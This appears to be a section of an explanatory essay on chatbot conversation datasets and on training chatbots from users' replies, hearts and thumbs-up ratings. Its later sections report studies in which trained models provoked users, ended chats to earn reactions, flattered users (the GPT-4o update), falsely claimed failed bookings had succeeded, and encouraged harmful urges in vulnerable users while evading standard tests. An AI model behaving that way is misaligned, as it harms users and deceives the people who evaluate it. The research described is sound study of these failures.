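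Meta's claim is reasonable in a narrower sense. ShareGPT's users picked out individual conversations, presumably ones they found useful or funny. Meta published a large share of the conversations people had with a public chatbot, including the dull and hostile parts, along with users' ratings. Xu and colleagues give as one reason for the release that companies with commercial chatbots kept such data private.

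Larger collections soon followed, although few include ratings:

| Collection | Conversations | Users | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 (2022–23) | 353,000 | Adults in the US trying a research chatbot | Thumbs up or down, with reasons |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) | 1 million | People trying out and comparing models | None |
| WildChat-1M (2024) | 1 million | People who wanted free access to ChatGPT | None |
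| WildChat-4.8M (to July 2025) | 3.2 million | The same service, continued | None |
| Arena Human Preference 140K (2025) | About 140,000 | People comparing two models | Choice of the better reply |
| ShareChat (2023–25) | 142,808 | People who published chats through a link | None |

The BlenderBot release has about a third as many conversations as WildChat-1M but more messages, because BlenderBot's conversations were longer. WildChat-1M has about 2.5 million turns, or roughly 5 million messages if each turn is a user's message and a reply.

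The collections also differ in what people used the chatbots for. Liu and colleagues find more edge cases and poorly defined tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were testing models, and more complex instructions in WildChat. Neither is well suited to studying casual conversation. *PIPPA* (2023) comes closer, with 25,940 conversations from Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Users submitted the conversations themselves, and the dataset records when they were submitted but not when they took place.

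BlenderBot's data are still unusual for research on ratings because crowdworkers labeled more than 9,600 of the replies that users had rated. Anyone can compare the two sets of judgements, which often disagree. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes another project with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, in which volunteers contribute their own chats. They can rate a whole conversation or, on one supported interface, each reply.

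The release is also useful for studying trolls, because it keeps the hostile conversations. WildChat-4.8M has about 4.8 million conversations, but its public version has only 3.2 million because toxic conversations were removed. Publishing toxic messages has risks. *ToxicChat* (2023), which released labeled messages from the Vicuna demo, warns that someone could train a toxic model on them or search them for messages that get past a safety classifier. The researchers published them anyway, partly because existing tools for detecting toxic messages were unreliable.

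BlenderBot's consent arrangements compare fairly well with those of other chat datasets. WildChat's users actively agreed to share their chats, but they got free access to ChatGPT in exchange. The Vicuna demo reserved the right to distribute users' messages under a licence that permits broad reuse. Yan and colleagues collected ShareChat's conversations from public links, so the users had agreed to publication but not necessarily to inclusion in a research dataset. BlenderBot's users accepted a general agreement and could also choose whether to share each conversation, though the value of that choice depends on the box's default setting.

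Public conversation data may still include too little from each person to judge individual users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that nearly 95% of the users in the larger WildChat collection had only one conversation, so a filter that judges people by their record would have little evidence about most of them. For the same reason, the paper uses another dataset, InVivoGPT, assembled using the European Union's data protection law, to follow how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

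### Who has used the conversations

Published reuse of the conversations seems to have been rare. The clearest case is a study by Pang and colleagues, who used them to test whether users' replies could serve as feedback in place of ratings. Pang and colleagues worked at Meta and New York University, and one of them, Jason Weston, had also worked on BlenderBot 3x, so even this study was not fully independent of the original team.

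An earlier study, *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), used BlenderBot 3 conversations from before the main release. It trained a second model to rewrite the chatbot's bad replies, guided by users' written complaints, and then trained the chatbot on the corrected versions. Xu and colleagues did not use this kind of free-text feedback. The 2023 release contains far more of these conversations, so other researchers could repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

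Other researchers have mostly chosen newer collections. Liu and colleagues studied feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. *Trust No Bot* (2024) called WildChat the best openly available resource of its kind. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinize chatbots' answers, combines ShareChat with the larger WildChat.

The preference is understandable, since BlenderBot 3's mistakes were those of a 2022 model and most people now use chatbots for tasks it could barely attempt. ParlAI's format and its archived code probably also put some researchers off. The age of the data matters less for other questions, such as how trolls behave over a long conversation or which replies people bother to rate. The experimental data, at least, also contain conversations from just before ChatGPT's release, which no later collection can provide.

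## Later attempts to learn from users' replies and reactions

Visitors to the BlenderBot website rated few of the bot's messages but replied to most of them. Pang and colleagues used these replies as training signals in their 2023 study of the released conversations. They report that the conversations are under a CC BY licence, which allows reuse with credit. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI described training much larger chatbots partly on users' emoji reactions and thumbs-up ratings.

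### What users did next

Pang and colleagues labeled the bot's messages, about 3.1 million in all, as good or bad according to what the user did next. They tried several rules separately:

- **Any reply:** the message was good if the user answered it at all, and bad if the conversation ended there.
- **Length:** it was good if the user's answer had at least 20 words or, in another version, at least five.
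- **Sentiment:** it was good if the answer had at least five words and an automatic classifier found it positive. A looser version also accepted neutral answers.
- **Joy:** it was good if the answer had at least five words and another classifier identified its main emotion as joy.

Suppose the bot asks about a user's dog and the user writes, "He's a spaniel who steals socks, and he makes me laugh every day." The bot's question would probably count as good under most of these rules, but it would count as bad under the 20-word rule because the user's answer has only 13 words.

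These labels depend on the user's answer, which doesn't exist yet when the bot chooses its reply. The researchers therefore trained a classifier for each rule to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message. The 3B BlenderBot model then generated 20 candidate replies, and the system used the one with the highest predicted score. This method doesn't change the chatbot's parameters.

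The classifiers reached 60% to 76% accuracy on test sets where random guessing would be right half the time. Predicting how much longer a conversation would last was even harder, and Pang and colleagues gave up on it.

Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with ordinary ones from the same model, with five people judging each pair. The lead in this table is the percentage of comparisons that the selected replies won minus the percentage that they lost:

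| Rule used to select replies | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

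The 20-word rule did best, winning 43% of comparisons and losing 31%, with the rest tied. Pang and colleagues report that its lead and the joy rule's lead are statistically significant, but the evidence is borderline. With 200 comparisons each, a simple two-sided test of wins against losses gives p-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.1. The researchers also began with 100 comparisons per rule and added another 100 only for the more promising ones, which favours rules that did well by chance in the first round.

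Some of the improvement may also come from choosing among 20 candidates by any sensible method. When the researchers compared the selected replies with the candidates to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability, the leads shrank to 7.5 points for the 20-word rule and 4 points for joy. They didn't test the replies on new users, so it's unknown whether people would have written more or enjoyed the conversation more.

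### How prolonging a conversation rewards provocation

Selecting chatbot messages likely to get any reply didn't improve quality and raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%. A message that draws "How dare you say that?" counts as a success because the user answered, while a friendly goodbye that ends a pleasant chat counts as a failure. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to favor provocative remarks, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the messages it selects may provoke people into responding one more time.

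The classifier's scores also left little room for improvement, since ordinary replies already averaged 0.957 out of 1. Selection raised the average to 0.999. Nearly all of the bot's messages were already likely to get an answer, so the rule selected for whatever made the last few percent of users respond.

Long answers can also mislead, since an angry user may write a tirade. Unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5% under the 20-word rule, although controversial replies stayed at 17%.

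Rules based on emotion largely remove the bot's incentive to provoke users, because an angry answer counts against it. The joy rule halved the share of controversial replies to 8.5%. But Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could also prevent serious discussion, for example about injustice. The joy rule may also miss good replies to sad news, because someone whose friend has just died is unlikely to respond with joy to even the kindest message.

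The researchers used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to label replies as controversial or unfriendly. Its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time, but if only 9% of replies are unfriendly, labeling none of them unfriendly would be right 91% of the time. The percentages are also based on only 200 replies per rule. The fall in controversial replies under the joy rule, from 34 of 200 to 17, is unlikely to be chance. The rise from 34 to 49 under the any-reply rule is less certain, and the changes in unfriendliness could easily be chance.

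The same language model was poor at picking the better of two replies. Its choices matched the researchers' on only 64.5% of pairs, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers, so Pang and colleagues relied on people for the main comparison.

### Training on "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a Love reaction. They do this for only about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta's researchers trained the chatbot to get more of these reactions.

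The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. Someone who already likes the chatbot is more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay.

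Meta trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, using a million messages, 10% of which had one. It used the messages without a heart as negative examples, even though most good answers don't get one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model still scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

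The researchers combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had learned from judgements by expert annotators. At each step, the chatbot, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, generated four replies to a prompt and trained on the best one. A penalty kept it from moving too far from the original model. The researchers trained three versions with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for Love, then tested them on the public:

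| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions in live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages, on top of the usual 1,000. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals for the increase are about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals don't account for one user leaving many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger and the moderate version's gain may be due to chance.

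The paper's introduction says the increase of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in the aggressive version's helpfulness score in the table. Reward-model scores have no natural unit, so the fall doesn't mean that version's answers were 16% less helpful, but the researchers preferred the moderate version as a better balance.

### Ending conversations to earn hearts

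Most of the visible change was in tone. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though they didn't get longer. Love reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

The chatbot also learned to end conversations. People often leave a heart when they finish chatting, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, a user repeatedly typed gibberish, and the aggressive version kept answering with goodbyes and good wishes. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

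This is the opposite of BlenderBot's result, where selecting for answers made the bot seek information more often. Users tend to answer questions and to give hearts at the end of a chat, so each system partly learned when users give a signal, which has little to do with whether a reply is good.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests counting the Love reward only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score. A cheerful farewell to someone who has just asked a question should then get no Love reward. The researchers left this for future work and instead limited the problem by giving the Love reward a low weight.

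### Refusals that users dislike

People rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even when it should. The Love model therefore sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Meta used a small safety classifier to remove such examples from the training data, but this barely reduced the bias. The researchers then decided against heavy filtering, which might have introduced other biases. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the problem.

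The second reward seems to have mostly worked. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both Love versions. The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts, so this rise may be due to chance. Relying on a second reward is still risky because it works only for the kinds of harm that the safety model detects.

*WildReward* had much more success by correcting labels. It trained reward models on about 186,000 examples of users' reactions in WildChat. Another language model searched for cases where users had complained about a justified refusal and corrected the labels for 572 of them. On test questions where refusing was the right choice, the smaller reward model was 90.4% accurate with the corrections and 28.5% accurate without them.

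The corrections also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% when the request was harmless and the model should have preferred a helpful answer. A chatbot trained with this reward model might therefore refuse too often.

The difference may be because *WildReward* changed the labels of wrongly criticized refusals, while Meta only tried to remove such refusals. Removing refusals without hearts still leaves the Love model with almost no examples of refusals that people liked. But the two projects also used different kinds of feedback, so correcting labels might have helped Meta less.

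### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

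OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's training combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

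OpenAI says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't describe a test in which it removed only the new reward. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but it is unknown how much.

Before the release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage. It decided to trust the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

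The trial with users was poorly suited to finding the problem. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers people preferred, and how they used the product. If people enjoy flattery, all three measures can improve as the model gets worse. The higher share of thumbs up that BlenderBot 3x received in its own public test has the same limitation.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company also trained its next major model to be less sycophantic, by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. In tests on prepared conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements of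 live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

The live figures are more useful because they come from real use. But as with BlenderBot's reward model, the same grader may have produced both the training reward and the test scores.

### When sincere users reward harmful replies

All of these failures could have happened without trolls. The people who argued with BlenderBot may have been really annoyed, and those who left hearts on goodbyes were probably being friendly. Troll filters flag people whose feedback differs from everyone else's, so they can't correct a preference that most users share.

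Experiments confirm that people can sincerely prefer advice that is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to one that didn't simply take their side. Afterwards, the first group was about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In all three of the study's experiments, people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more inclined to use the sycophantic chatbot again.

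Some of those 800 people may have been in the right. But in the two other experiments, about 1,600 participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and the effects were larger. The study measured what people intended to do right after reading a reply or having one conversation, so it can't show how many relationships suffered.

Users can also reward a bad reply because they don't know it is bad. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

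In another test, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Only 2% gave high ratings to replies that encouraged these urges. The chatbot learned to identify those users from their background information and encouraged their urges, while still giving the others proper advice. With so few vulnerable users, training did not change the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

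The users in these tests were language models that the researchers had designed to be exploitable, so the results don't show how often this would happen with real people. Troll filters may not help. In the booking test, the chatbot could fool every user in the same way, so no user's ratings would stand out. In the other test, a filter might find the vulnerable 2%, but only if each of them had rated enough replies.

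Kongsilp's simulated customers were fooled in much the same way, and thanked an assistant for changes it hadn't made. In the study's two-week shopping experiments, assistants trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to end with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs).

### Checking the replies themselves

Another approach is to check the content of each training example, regardless of who supplied it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Meta project that did this and included two of the BlenderBot 3x researchers. When a user in the WildChat conversations asked for a change or pointed out a problem, a language model rewrote the chatbot's earlier reply accordingly. The researchers then trained a chatbot to prefer the rewritten version.

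A reward model removed rewrites that it scored below the original reply, and another filter removed other low-quality examples. This filtering raised the chatbot's gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on tests based on real users' conversations, and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard tests. It can also reject a harmful request from a sincere user, which a troll filter would probably let through.

But the reward model also used a summary of each user's preferences, based on their earlier conversations. This helps if someone likes short answers or plenty of statistics, though it could reward flattery if they like to be told they are right. The method therefore needs a separate test for sycophancy.

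Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that filtering out harmful conversations can replace one harmful behavior with another. They had GPT-4o mini remove such conversations from the training data. In the booking test, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. GPT-4o mini was much worse at detecting this harm than the false claims.
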